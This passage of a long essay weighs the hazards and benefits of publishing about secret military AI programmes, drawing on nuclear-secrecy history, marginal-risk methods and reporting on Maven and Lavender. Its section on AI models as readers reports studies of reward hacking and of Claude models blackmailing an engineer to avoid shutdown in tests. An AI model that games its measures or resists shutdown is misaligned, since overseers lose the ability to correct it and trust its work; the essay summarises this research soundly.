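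Hansen's letter is fairly good evidence that a determined amateur could learn a lot from open sources. It is weaker evidence that the information would have come out without the lawsuit, because Hansen wrote only after receiving a copy of the Argonne scientists' complaint. The lawsuit also did some of the damage the government feared. Morland's article was one outsider's guess, and a foreign weapons designer would have had to wonder whether it was right until American officials went to court over it. A month after publication, Morland printed corrections based partly on information he gathered during the trial.

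No one has shown that the article helped anybody build a bomb, and analysts disagree about whether any country has developed a hydrogen bomb since. For someone writing about secret AI work, confirmation is probably the most useful part of the story. If a former employee of an AI company repeats a rumour that thousands of people have already read, readers learn that an insider believes it.

### The Nth Country Experiment

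Fifteen years before the lawsuit, the government had tried to measure how much could be learned from the open literature. Livermore Laboratory in California called this project the Nth Country Experiment, "Nth country" being the analysts' name for whichever state might get the bomb next. The National Security Archive (2025), which obtains and publishes declassified documents, has released new records of the project.

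In the spring of 1964 Livermore asked two physicists with recent doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a militarily significant nuclear weapon from unclassified sources. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. The laboratory gave them security clearances, since anything they produced would be secret by law, but they had to avoid classified information. They could communicate with the committee supervising them only in writing, so that they could not learn from someone's expression that they were on the right track.

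Livermore expected the work to take a year, but it lasted until the end of 1966 and took about three person-years. The physicists held a hypothetical test in April 1967. They learned only after their final briefing at Livermore that the bomb would have worked, with an explosion about as large as the one at Hiroshima.

The experiment therefore showed that an expert could derive the design of a simple atomic bomb, and it indicated how much work this took. If somebody had published a complete design in 1964, a similar team would have saved at most about three person-years. That estimate is much more useful than knowing that the information is "all in the library".

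Most people would have needed longer. James Frank, who edited the laboratory's report, doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, because these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They could also use Livermore's computers, and they knew from the start that a bomb was possible. On the other hand, they chose the harder of two known approaches, partly because it was more interesting, and two reviewers pointed out that a government might care more about quick results.

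Anyone with a design would also need nuclear material to build a bomb. The report estimated that a plant to make it would cost about $60 million at the prices of the time, plus roughly $10 million a year to run with several hundred staff. The physicists also wrote that they saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without testing it, which suggests that Morland's readers were further from a weapon than Judge Warren feared.

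The Department of Energy still withholds the list of open publications that the physicists used. Every item on it was public in the 1960s, but a bomb-maker could use it to learn which of many thousands of publications were worth reading. The National Security Archive is appealing against some of the department's other deletions, but it found it hard to fault the judgement that design information needs special protection. A list of the public papers that a secret AI programme had found most useful would be hazardous for the same reason.

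### "Deadline" and the problem of sudden silence

During the Second World War, a science fiction magazine defended a story to US censors by arguing that the information in it was already public. In June 1943 the US Office of Censorship had asked some 13,000 newspapers and every radio station to avoid mentioning atomic energy, uranium or a list of other elements, but it overlooked fiction. In March 1944 *Astounding Science-Fiction* published "Deadline", Cleve Cartmill's story about an agent sent to destroy an enemy's atomic bomb. Most of its technical passages came from letters to Cartmill by the magazine's editor, John W. Campbell.

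The New York Review of Science Fiction's *Beyond "Deadline"* (2017) recounts the investigation that followed. An Army counter-intelligence officer appeared in Campbell's office, and other agents monitored Cartmill's mail and had his letter carrier question him about the story. Two acquaintances of Campbell told investigators that the story contained only information anyone could easily get. A security officer at Oak Ridge, where the Manhattan Project purified uranium, consulted his own experts and realised that this might well be true. But it bothered him that the story put the information in one convenient package and openly discussed steps the project was taking in secret.

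The information in the story was of little use to a physicist. Wellerstein (2014), in *Death dust, 1941*, notes that most of its specifics are wrong. Campbell's 1941 article was similarly mixed, right about which form of uranium mattered but wrong about much of the rest. Lobner's *Deadline* draws on a 1984 history of the investigation, which led to no charges, to identify more plausible worries. Such stories could start people speculating about the real project, and they could help staff who knew only their own part of it to understand the whole.

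Lynskey, in *How Literature Predicted and Portrayed the Atom Bomb*, writes that when the Army told Campbell to stop publishing atomic stories, he replied that readers were used to them and would become suspicious if they suddenly disappeared. It is uncertain whether this persuaded the Army. Scientifictionist (1946), a fan magazine, reported that it did, as does a New Yorker interview from August 1945 quoted in a forum thread, *John W. Campbell and his Los Alamos Subscribers*. But according to the New York Review of Science Fiction, there is no known surviving record of his reply, and no more atomic war stories appeared over the next year. The claim that he persuaded the Army may well have come from Campbell himself, in an interview given the same month that Hiroshima made his magazine look prophetic.

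The argument is sound even if the Army rejected it. Flyorov, the Soviet physicist, inferred an American bomb project from such a gap in the journals. Wellerstein points out that Campbell's own 1941 article was one of many to remark that American scientists had stopped talking about fission. An overreaction can reveal even more than silence. Lynskey describes how an editor asked permission in 1945 to print a story by Philip Wylie about uranium bombs. Officials suppressed the story and put Wylie under house arrest in a hotel, which must have suggested to him that his guess was close.

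If a forum that regularly discusses military AI deletes every thread about one site on the same afternoon, its users will conclude that the site is important. The forum would do better to let the ordinary discussion continue and leave out any new details. Campbell's argument doesn't justify adding such details, and it applies only to people who already discuss the subject, because a blogger who has never mentioned a programme reveals nothing by staying silent about it.

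### Measuring what a publication adds

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a method for measuring marginal risk. They were concerned with foundation models, the large AI systems behind products such as chatbots, and with what happens when a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone can then run and modify the model, and the developer can't monitor what they do with it. The method has six steps, which carry over well to a report on, say, an army's AI system for choosing targets:

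1. **Specify the threat.** A rival army copies the system, for example, or an enemy learns to fool it.
2. **Establish the existing risk.** What could that rival do already, using what it knows and can find?
3. **Establish the existing defences.** The rival may lack the chips, or the army may already be changing the system.
4. **Look for evidence of the marginal risk.** The writer compares the rival's position with and without the report.
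5. **Ask how hard it would be to defend against the added risk.** An army can fix a software flaw more easily than it can move a base.
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.**

The ladder helps with steps 2 and 4. Whether a fact was obscure or widely discussed is part of the existing risk, and the marginal risk is the change a post makes to that risk.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that research was not good enough to establish the marginal risk of open models for misuses such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. They found that earlier studies disagreed partly because the studies covered different steps and made different assumptions. People arguing about a blog post also address different steps. One person says that the rival's engineers already know everything in it (step 2), another says that nobody could defend against what it describes (step 5), and both may be right.

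The method soon entered the wider debate about open models. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, set out the six steps in its review of earlier work. It also covered a related policy brief that recommends comparing open models either with closed ones or with older technologies. The choice of baseline can decide the answer, and a writer has to choose one too. A post about a secret programme may add a lot to what newspapers have printed but nothing to what a rival's spies have reported.

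Judging each publication by its marginal effect overlooks how small effects add up. Suppose a project needs three person-years of work and each of ten posts saves 5 percent of whatever work remains. Each post looks negligible, but together they cut the job to about 1.8 person-years. Each new writer can also point to the earlier posts as proof that the subject is public. When many people are writing about the same programme, it makes sense to consider the combined effect of their posts as well as the effect of the next one.

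### A post about an "AI overhang"

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, reasoned about marginal effects less formally when he considered whether the forum should curate a post on a possible "AI overhang". Curating a post means featuring it and sending it to more readers. In an overhang, developers already have the means to build much more powerful AI but have not yet realised it or acted on it. A post about this could do harm by prompting an AI company to act. A user asked Habryka what had convinced him that the post was not an infohazard.

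He answered that, as far as he could tell, many machine learning researchers already held the view, so the post would change few minds among them. A good write-up could still help, because people coordinate more easily when they know others have read the same argument. He also thought this post covered safety more fully than whichever post would eventually replace it. It had already spread on Hacker News, a site popular with programmers. Curation would mostly bring it to people concerned about safety, so holding it back would mainly have hindered them.

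This is a good defence of his decision to promote something that was already widely discussed. It is a weaker defence of writing the post in the first place, when the argument was still scattered among private conversations. His estimate of what researchers believed was an impression, and secrecy depended most on a few executives with large budgets not knowing the argument. It is reasonable to consider what another author would probably have published if many people are about to make the same point. But almost any author can use this defence, so it needs some evidence that someone else is about to publish.

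### AI research tools

Several levels of the ladder depend on how much effort people will put into searching. An obscure document used to be fairly safe because few people had time to look for it. Since 2025 AI companies have offered research agents that search the web, read many pages in several languages and write up what they find with references, often within minutes. Material that was published but obscure is becoming findable by search, and for many subjects anyone can now ask an agent to assemble the pieces.

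AI has made language less of a barrier. The annotated English translation of the PLA Daily article appeared the year after the original. An AI model can now draft a readable translation almost immediately, although the ambiguous term for AGI would still need a careful human reader. Research agents also make it easier to trace AI chips to their owners, which is possible for most of the world's supply, according to *How to Catch a GPU*.

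A compilation of public facts is less hazardous than it used to be, because an adversary can make its own, and it is also less useful to everyone else. New facts have become more hazardous, because software can compare them with what is already online. A date in an anecdote or a skyline in a photograph may be enough to identify a source or building that the writer thought was disguised.

These tools collect guesses and hoaxes along with facts, and a user who can't tell which is which gains much less from them. They also depend on someone asking the right question, so a post can still do harm by drawing attention to a neglected use of AI, even when a search would turn up every supporting fact.

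A writer can adapt the Livermore experiment to test a draft. The writer asks a research agent the question an adversary would start from, without showing it the draft, and sees how much of the draft it can reconstruct. Mentioning the key insight in the question would spoil the test. If the agent reconstructs nearly everything, the draft probably adds little for that adversary. Failure is weaker evidence that the draft would help the adversary, because a government has more time and trained analysts, and next year's agent may succeed. The question goes to the company that runs the agent, so it should not contain anything confidential.

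### When the adversary knows and the public does not

Publishing a fact that is already widely known does less harm, but also less good. If every newspaper has covered a programme, another post tells neither rivals nor voters anything new. A writer who claims that a fact is too well known to be dangerous, but that the public urgently needs to hear it, has to explain how both can be true.

The case for publishing is strongest when an enemy already knows something that the public does not. When the United States secretly bombed Cambodia in 1969, the people being bombed knew, but most of Congress and the American public did not. Such secrecy does little to keep information from an enemy, but it prevents citizens from objecting. In military AI, the closest parallel would be a targeting system that an enemy has already faced in battle but that the legislature of the country using it has never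 discussed.

Secrecy can also leave the public with a false belief that the rival doesn't share. After a Soviet nuclear test in August 1953, newspapers reported that the Soviet Union had exploded a hydrogen bomb. The device was less advanced than that, but secrecy prevented American scientists from saying so publicly. A correction would have taught the Soviet government nothing about its own bomb, though it might have revealed how well the Americans could analyse Soviet tests.

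An outsider can seldom prove that an adversary already knows something, so a writer who claims this should name the adversary and give the evidence, such as an article in its own military press or a public record that a spy had passed the material on. Even if a rival government has the information, a criminal group may not. If the only evidence is that a competent intelligence service ought to have found out, the writer is guessing and should treat the information as new to that adversary.

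## Working out who will read it

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objected to a colleague's test for information hazards. The colleague wanted people to call an idea hazardous only if they had strong evidence that it would substantially advance AI capabilities and that it worked in real systems at scale. The idea also had to be unknown to the field and have no bearing on safety. Byrnes thought people should first ask what exactly they were deciding to say, to whom, and in what context.

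His example was the next fundamental change in how people build AI. He argued that somebody has probably proposed it already, but that it never caught on, perhaps because nobody had shown that it worked or because the explanation was confusing. If an unknown person now announces that the answer is X, little happens even if X is right, because unknown people make such announcements all the time. The same claim might be dangerous if it came from a leader of the field giving a keynote at a major conference, from someone who controls research funding, or from someone who explains things well, or if it came with code that anyone could run.

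An idea that has been public for years can therefore become hazardous when a prominent person repeats it, so the "already public" defence is weaker for well-known writers than for obscure ones. Byrnes was writing about techniques, which an engineer can test. But few readers can test a claim about a secret programme, so they depend even more on who is making it.

Take the sentence "The army is training a very large AI model at a hidden site." In a pseudonymous forum post, it reaches people who enjoy picking arguments apart and may well find any mistake in it. In a newspaper, readers assume that a reporter has checked it, and ministers have to answer questions about it. If a retired general says it in a conference talk, the audience will suspect that he knows it from his old job, even if he only read it online. The story of the drone that "killed" its operator began as a conference anecdote.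 In a private memo, the sentence reaches an official who can act on it and hardly anyone else. But outsiders can't correct a memo they never see, so a mistake in one can last longer than a mistake made in public.

### Differential disclosure

Gregory Lewis, the biosecurity researcher who led the work on biological information hazards, recommends differential disclosure. This means sharing information in the way that helps those who will use it well more than those who will misuse it. He expects it to favour telling everyone in many cases:

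- Hardly anyone wants to misuse the information.
- Those who want to misuse it can't.
- They know it already, so publication only lets everyone else catch up.
- The writer has no more selective way to reach the people who need it.

Selective sharing makes sense when none of these holds. Lewis gives the example of the FBI, which may be much better than terrorists at finding weak points that terrorists could exploit, so blogging about its exercises to find them would be unwise.

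Sometimes a very small audience is enough. In a post on hazards in biology, Crawford, Adamson and Ladish noted that telling one key researcher, or publishing in the journal of an obscure subfield, can bring almost all the benefit of sharing an idea while avoiding most of the risk. This approach suits a report of a software flaw in a targeting system, because only the people who can fix the flaw need the details. It doesn't suit a report that a government is hiding a programme from its own legislature, because the officials best placed to act may be the ones hiding it.

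Publishing can also help one opponent and withholding another. Lewis and colleagues describe how the virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta in 2011 that his laboratory had made H5N1 bird flu contagious in a mammal. A committee advising the US government then recommended against publishing the work. Publication might have helped someone who wanted to make a dangerous strain. But people who monitor wild flu needed to know which mutations to look for, so withholding the work would have helped the natural virus, which Lewis and colleagues count as a kind of bad actor. Military AI can pose the same dilemma. An enemy could exploit a published account of how a targeting system fails, but if the account is withheld, an allied army may buy the system without knowing about the failure.

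Lewis agreed with a critic that, other things being equal, people in secret organisations reason worse and are more prone to corruption. They disagreed about whether the damage builds up over time, in which case even useful secrecy would eventually stop being worthwhile. Lewis saw no clear decline in bodies such as the US National Security Agency, which have worked in secret for decades, though he admitted that the evidence was murky. The disagreement matters little for a single memo, but more for a community that might get into the habit of discussing all military AI in private groups, where outsiders cannot point out its mistakes.

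One partial compromise is to use jargon that only professionals understand. Lewis and colleagues mention this option but warn that the obscurity may not last. Jargon now offers less protection because anyone can ask a chatbot to explain a technical paragraph. More practical options, such as private briefings and redaction, arise when the writer chooses what to publish and where.

### Listing the readers

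To use any of this, a writer needs some idea of which groups will read the text, in what proportions, and what each can do with it. It helps to list the groups and estimate how likely each is to read the text, believe it and act on it. The table does this for an imaginary forum post that uses procurement notices to argue that a foreign army is training a large AI model at a particular site.

| Group | Will they read it? | Will they believe it? | What could they do? |
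|---|---|---|---|
| Rival states | Probably, since their analysts look for such things | They can check it against satellites and spies | Speed up their own work, or target the site |
| AI developers | Probably, if people in the field share it | If it is technically plausible | Copy any method it gives, or cite it when asking for money or looser rules |
| Officials | Seldom at first hand; more often through staff or the press | More readily if someone they know vouches for it | Order an inquiry, fund a programme or open talks |
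| Safety researchers | Very likely on a forum about AI risk | Some will, and others will argue | Find mistakes, gather more evidence, advise officials |
| Journalists | Fairly likely | Careful ones will check first | Pass it on to every other group |
| The public | Unlikely, unless the press covers it | Often on the strength of a headline | Demand answers from their representatives |
| Small malicious groups | Unlikely | It hardly matters | Almost nothing with news of a data centre, but a lot with a software flaw |

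A group affects the outcome only if it passes all three questions. One aide who drafts a defence budget matters more than a million curious readers who can't act on the post, but writers tend to consider only how many people will read it. The answers also depend on the content. If the same post included a new training method, AI developers would become the most important readers. The writer then uses these rough judgements to weigh benefits against harms.

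The government that runs the programme needs a separate line because it already knows whether the post is true. It learns from the post that somebody has noticed the programme, and it may respond by looking for the source or hiding the site better.

Writers can easily overlook a reader altogether. Lewis and colleagues give the example of the Geneva Protocol, the 1925 treaty in which governments publicly renounced biological weapons. Japan took it as a sign that Western powers thought such weapons were useful, and the treaty helped inspire a Japanese programme whose weapons were used in the Second World War. The diplomats probably thought of other governments as parties to the treaty, and didn't consider that one of them might see it as a reason to develop the weapons.

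### Who reads LessWrong and the EA Forum

Much of the discussion of secret AI programmes takes place on LessWrong and on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, a site for people trying to work out how to do the most good. LessWrong's users have surveyed themselves on and off since 2009. *2022 Survey Results* covers 186 people, about half of them in the United States. Nearly half had also taken that year's survey of readers of Astral Codex Ten, a popular blog by Scott Alexander, so the two audiences overlap. Respondents to one of the LessWrong surveys were about 30 on average, and more than three-quarters were between 20 and 39. Astral Codex Ten's readers are somewhat older. *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey* gives their average age in 2025 as 37.6, compared with 50 for American adults in a national survey.

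LessWrong's surveys give an unclear picture of who uses the site, partly because the number of respondents depends on advertising. There were 3,083 respondents in 2016, 61 in 2020 and 558 in 2023, and readership can't have changed that much. *2023 Survey Results* (Screwtape, 2024) explains that responses that year came in bursts because the organiser advertised the survey in one place after another to see what happened. The demographic data may still be "our best view into who's using the site", as *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* puts it.

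LessWrong's operators counted about 4.2 million users in 2025, though many presumably followed one link and never came back. Even the largest survey of readers had fewer than one respondent per thousand users counted. People who fill in a long voluntary questionnaire are probably the most attached to the site. People who read without an account are less likely to take part, and an intelligence analyst has good reason not to. A writer therefore can't tell from a survey's country breakdown whether a foreign government reads the forum.

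A headcount also doesn't measure readers' influence. LessWrong's operators have said that ideas from the site heavily influenced leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI developers. They were raising money at the time, which gave them a reason to exaggerate, but others have noticed the same thing. A contributor to the thread *Examples of self-fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment* thought that Scott Alexander had significantly influenced several leading AI companies. Alexander's best-known essay uses the god Moloch as a name for competition that drives everyone towards results nobody wants, and the contributor joked that Alexander may have summoned Moloch by describing it.

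LessWrong and the EA Forum may have readers in China too. Matt Clifford, who helped prepare Britain's 2023 AI safety summit, visited the Beijing Academy of AI beforehand. He was struck by how closely the risks people there wanted to discuss matched those in a typical post on either forum. He didn't know whether the forums were the cause. Chinese and Western researchers had been meeting for years, so the ideas may have spread that way instead.

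There is less evidence about who reads the EA Forum. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports what people in the effective altruism movement believe, not who reads the forum. Respondents seemed lukewarm about longtermism, the view that protecting the distant future should be a top moral priority, although critics questioned how to interpret that result. A post that takes longtermism for granted may therefore lose some of its intended readers.

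A writer can reasonably assume that a LessWrong post will reach mostly young adults, many of them American, along with a few people at AI companies and in governments who won't show up in any survey. Those few people may account for most of the post's effect, good or bad.

### How "AI 2027" reached Chinese readers

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published "AI 2027" with Scott Alexander and three others. It is a month-by-month story of how AI might overtake people. In it, China's government gathers the country's AI research around a fictional company, DeepCent, and Chinese spies steal an American model. The story has one ending in which AI wipes out humanity and another in which people slow down and keep some control. By the end of the year its website's designers had counted more than 9 million views, and the US vice-president had read it.

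*Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* analysed nine items, mostly from 4 to 7 April, found by searching news sites, video platforms, forums and blogs. The first appeared within a day of the report's release and ran on two mainstream sites, Sina Finance and The Paper. Its headline described a doomsday timeline in which humans become "NPCs", the background characters in a video game. The article included a timeline of the scenario with every reference to China removed.

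Other items had similar gaps. One user posted the first 46 minutes of a three-hour podcast interview with the authors, stopping before the sections on the race with China and on AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. A blogger who did discuss the espionage thinly disguised China as "East Big", but he left out the ending in which people keep control, which made disaster seem inevitable. The most faithful summary, labelled as science fiction, even mentioned Taiwan. It had 24 views two weeks later. Several items gave the report's length as 76 pages instead of 71, so their writers probably copied from one another.

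The researchers describe engagement as uniformly low. That fits the two videos, which had 105 and 844 views, but not a thread on the question-and-answer site Zhihu, which had more than 155,000. Commenters there seem to have read the English original, and many objected to China's role as the villain. Some suspected that the authors wanted to influence American policy. A few responded by calling for China to be more hawkish towards the United States.

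People in China could open the site itself without special software, so the researchers think the writers probably censored themselves. They suggest that a change in this pattern, such as consistent blocking of foreign AGI forecasts, could show that Beijing had begun to treat AGI as a security matter. However, they could not tell who had made the cuts, and they warn against reading too much into one case.

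The parts about China were the first to be cut from the mainstream version, and where they survived, many readers took them as hostility. If a writer publishes an accusation about a Chinese programme in English, most Chinese citizens may therefore never see it, or may take it as proof that Americans want a race. Officials can read the original, but public view counts don't show whether they did. The evidence is also limited to nine items from a few days, with no readership figures for the two largest outlets. "AI 2027" was openly a scenario, and censors might treat a report about a real military site more strictly.

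### AI models as readers

Developers first train language models on enormous quantities of text from the internet (pretraining), then teach them to behave as the developers want (post-training). A public post may therefore end up as training data. In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI*, Turner (2025) worried that models might learn to misbehave from text about AI misbehaving. If so, publishing a report on dangerous AI could make later models slightly more dangerous.

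In January 2025, Hu, Wright and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested a version of this in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. They generated documents claiming that the company's model, Claude, often "reward hacks", meaning that it games the measure of success instead of doing what the user wants. The documents discussed reward hacking without showing examples of it. After training on them, the largest model reward hacked in 9.1 percent of test responses, up from 4.7 percent. Training instead on documents claiming that Claude never reward hacks lowered the rate to 3.5 percent. Realistic post-training then removed nearly all of the increase in the worst behaviour, such as deception, though some milder effects remained.

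Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, went further and trained small models from scratch, varying only the text about AI. They gave each model thousands of scenarios with two options, one of them harmful but tempting, such as avoiding a shutdown. They based one scenario on a passage from "AI 2027". The table shows how often each model chose the harmful option before post-training.

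| Text about AI in the training data | Scenarios covered by the added documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The second row suggests that ordinary writing about AI made these models worse. But adding about 1 percent of bad examples made little further difference, and none on scenarios that the documents hadn't covered. Good examples helped far more than bad ones hurt. After post-training, the model trained on the extra bad examples chose the harmful option less often than the one trained on ordinary text, which is the opposite of what we would expect if training on text about bad AI simply made models behave badly.

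These models were far smaller than commercial ones, and a choice between two written options is a crude test. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes an attempt to repeat the result on a more capable model. The researchers trained it on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents, then taught it to reason through mathematics and coding problems. The documents still had some effect on its answers to similar multiple-choice questions. In more realistic conversations and tasks, the model behaved much the same whether the documents were good or bad.

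Anthropic has published evidence on the other side. In fictional tests, its Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, concluded that the main cause was a gap in safety training, which had consisted mostly of ordinary chat. They think that in an unfamiliar situation the model fell back on what its pretraining text had led it to expect of an AI. It behaved worse when the test gave the AI a name other than Claude, which fits that explanation. Training on documents about the company's principles, together with stories about admirable AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, which shows that good stories can help. The researchers thought the model had probably picked up its bad expectations from science fiction, but they did not test this by removing science fiction from the pretraining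 text.

The AI Futures Project had an obvious interest in the question because it published "AI 2027". Its *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that post-training shapes a model's values much more than pretraining does, and that one more story is "a drop in the ocean". If this turns out to be wrong, it says, developers should filter their training data, which is easier than persuading everyone to stop writing about AI risk. OpenAI's results support the first point, while Anthropic's blackmail tests suggest that post-training can leave gaps.

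The best argument for publishing a single report is that it would have little effect on a model trained on it. A 1,500-word report comes to about 2,000 tokens, the word fragments in which developers measure text. Tice and colleagues added about 5 billion tokens of bad examples in pretraining, equivalent to 2.5 million such reports, and found a rise of six percentage points.

Most news of a secret programme also wouldn't have this effect, because its subject is different. The documents in the experiments described AI systems deceiving people or resisting control, whereas a report about a hidden data centre describes buildings, chips and budgets. The closest match would be a story about a named military system that turned on its operators. One expert told the AI Futures Project that texts about a specific model may be more of a concern, because a later model might identify with it. Even so,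 the public interest in a true story of that kind would far outweigh its likely effect on training.

*Consider keeping your threat models private*, an EA Forum post from early 2025, took a similar view of descriptions of how AI might cause harm. Its author thought most of them could stay public, but advised privacy for dangers that are new, hard to think of or especially horrific. In reply, someone offered to look into making posts visible only to logged-in users. That might keep out the software that collects training data, but a foreign analyst could open an account.

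People now ask chatbots about the news, and a chatbot's short summary of a post about a suspected programme may leave out the word "suspected". This is another reason to state the doubt in the same sentence as the claim.

### When a post for specialists reaches everyone

The research on AI models as readers also changed audience. Hu and colleagues called their work preliminary and asked readers to treat it like an informal talk to fellow researchers in a lab meeting. About a week later, the EA Forum post on threat models was using the results in a debate about what people should publish, though its author was careful and repeated the main limitations.

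The blackmail finding reached a wider audience. Anthropic released it in May 2026 as a technical post, a social media thread and a blog post for the public. In the technical post, the company attributed the behaviour mainly to gaps in its safety training and described science fiction as the likely source of the model's expectations. Within days, Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) and Leistner's Euronews article *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts* (2026) had reached general readers. Both headlines reflected what the company had told the public, that internet text portraying AI as evil was the main cause. But anyone who saw only the headlines would blame novelists and would not learn about the gaps in the company's training.

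Audience drift happens when a text written for one group reaches another. Specialists know how much weight to give a "preliminary" result and who tends to exaggerate. Each new audience knows less of this and sees a shorter version of the text. When a post about a secret programme first appears, its readers may understand that "consistent with a data centre" is a weak claim. By the time it reaches a legislator, the claim may have become "satellite images show data centre".

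A writer can't control who quotes a public post, so it is safest to assume that journalists, officials and the programme's own security staff will see it. A detail that would be safe only among specialists doesn't belong in a public post, however few people usually read the forum. A hurried reporter will probably quote the opening, so it also helps to start with two plain sentences giving the claim and the main reason to doubt it, and to discuss the evidence after that.

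Once information has spread beyond its intended readers, it is hard to contain. Lewis and colleagues warn that arguing publicly about whether someone should have released hazardous information spreads it further and shows bad actors which methods experts fear most. Someone who spots a dangerous detail in another person's post should therefore write to the author privately instead of complaining in the comments, which would draw more people to it.

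## Weighing the benefits against the harms

A writer who has worked through the harms has a fairly exact list of them, with the sentence that causes each one and the reader who might act on it. The benefits are often still a phrase such as "the public has a right to know". This difference in detail favours not publishing, because people tend to give a specific danger more weight than a vague benefit. It is fairer to describe the benefits just as specifically, by identifying who would learn something from the report and what useful thing they would then do.

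The usual arguments for publishing a report on a secret AI programme are that legislators and voters could restrain the programme, outsiders could find mistakes in it, people could prepare for its effects, and governments could negotiate about it. The evidence is stronger for some of these benefits than for others.

### What reporting has done for oversight

The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. In July 2025 Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each signed a contract worth up to $200 million to build AI prototypes for the US military. The official announcements gave few details of the terms. The documents, many of them heavily redacted, show that the companies agreed to advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy and to forecast the risks of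 their own future models, and that they could receive briefings on military missions and threats. A February 2026 amendment lets OpenAI's engineers work inside combatant commands, the headquarters that run US military operations.

Legislators and critics can use facts like these. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, objected that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products. She could not have applied that objection to these contracts while their terms were secret. The published terms give an enemy very little, because they do not explain how any system works. The government blacked out the entire section headed "System Oversight", so the public still can't tell what oversight OpenAI's system receives.

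The site's second report, The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), is about a contract document that describes OpenAI models for national security work with "minimal refusal rates", meaning that they would seldom refuse a request. OpenAI said it had rejected this wording and that the document was an early draft. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and a government lawyer at first confirmed that this was one, but withdrew the confirmation hours later, after the site contacted OpenAI. OpenAI may well be right, but neither the company nor the Pentagon gave The Intercept the final text, so readers could not check. If OpenAI is right, the secrecy is damaging its reputation without any obvious security benefit.

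Reporting on AI in targeting has covered how people use the software more than how it works. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and its Hebrew sister site Local Call published an investigation of Lavender, a system that marked tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. In an extract that Longreads (2024) reproduced, an intelligence source said that people acted as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to check that it was a man. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and called the system a database for cross-checking intelligence. Fortune (2024) pointed out that warnings about AI in war had concentrated on autonomous weapons like those in *The Terminator*. Lavender raised the different problem of a person formally approving targets with very little review.

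The 20-second figure has high public value and is of almost no use to an enemy. The investigation also included examples of behaviour that could raise a person's score, which might have helped a militant avoid notice, but these came from a book that the commander of an Israeli intelligence unit had already published.

Accuracy figures for Maven, the Pentagon's main AI targeting platform, are harder to classify. According to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), Maven correctly identified tanks 60 percent of the time in early tests, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30 percent in snow. A legislator deciding whether to fund the system needs the comparison with human analysts, but an enemy would be more interested in how snow affects its accuracy. Neither would learn much about Maven today from tests this old, but a writer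 with new results of this kind could publish the human comparison and leave out the effects of weather.

It is hard to show that any of this changed what governments do, and the clearest effect was on a company. In August 2025 the Guardian reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was keeping an enormous store of intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft began a review because of the article, and in September its president, Brad Smith, told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (2025) that it had disabled a set of services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The intelligence unit seems to have moved the data by then, so the article may not have changed the surveillance very much. According to an account reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the move came within days of the article, and intelligence sources expected the unit to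 use Amazon's servers instead.

In Washington, reporting and political action have followed each other closely. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a strike on an elementary school in Minab killed more than a hundred people, most of them children. The New York Times reported that Pentagon investigators had preliminarily found US forces responsible. A day later, according to Common Dreams, Democrats in the House of Representatives asked the defence secretary whether Maven had picked out the school and whether a person had checked. Officials blamed outdated intelligence, and nobody has publicly attributed the strike to an AI error. In July, before the Pentagon had finished investigating, a letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) demanded the full investigation for Congress and an unclassified version for the public. The radio station WOKV reported that senators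 also tried to withhold the defence secretary's travel money until he handed over that report and others.

Just Security lists six Senate bills on military AI from May and June 2026. Several address failures that journalists had described. One would require AI systems used to apply force to make no more errors than trained people, and another would require tests in realistic surroundings with civilians present. None of the bills fully defines the "meaningful human control" that the 20-second checks seem to lack. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that on 10 June a committee approved rules stressing human judgement as part of the annual defence bill. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

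The order of events suggests that the reporting mattered, though the senators may have acted for other reasons, including the Pentagon's public quarrel with Anthropic. The pressure has continued, with critics telling a Washington hearing in September that AI targeting may move faster than people can check it, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Law360's *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* describes a letter complaining that the Pentagon had put adopting AI ahead of governing it. A writer can claim that a report on military AI may help to start an inquiry or a bill, but the evidence falls well short of supporting a promise that it will stop a programme.

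### Errors that insiders protect

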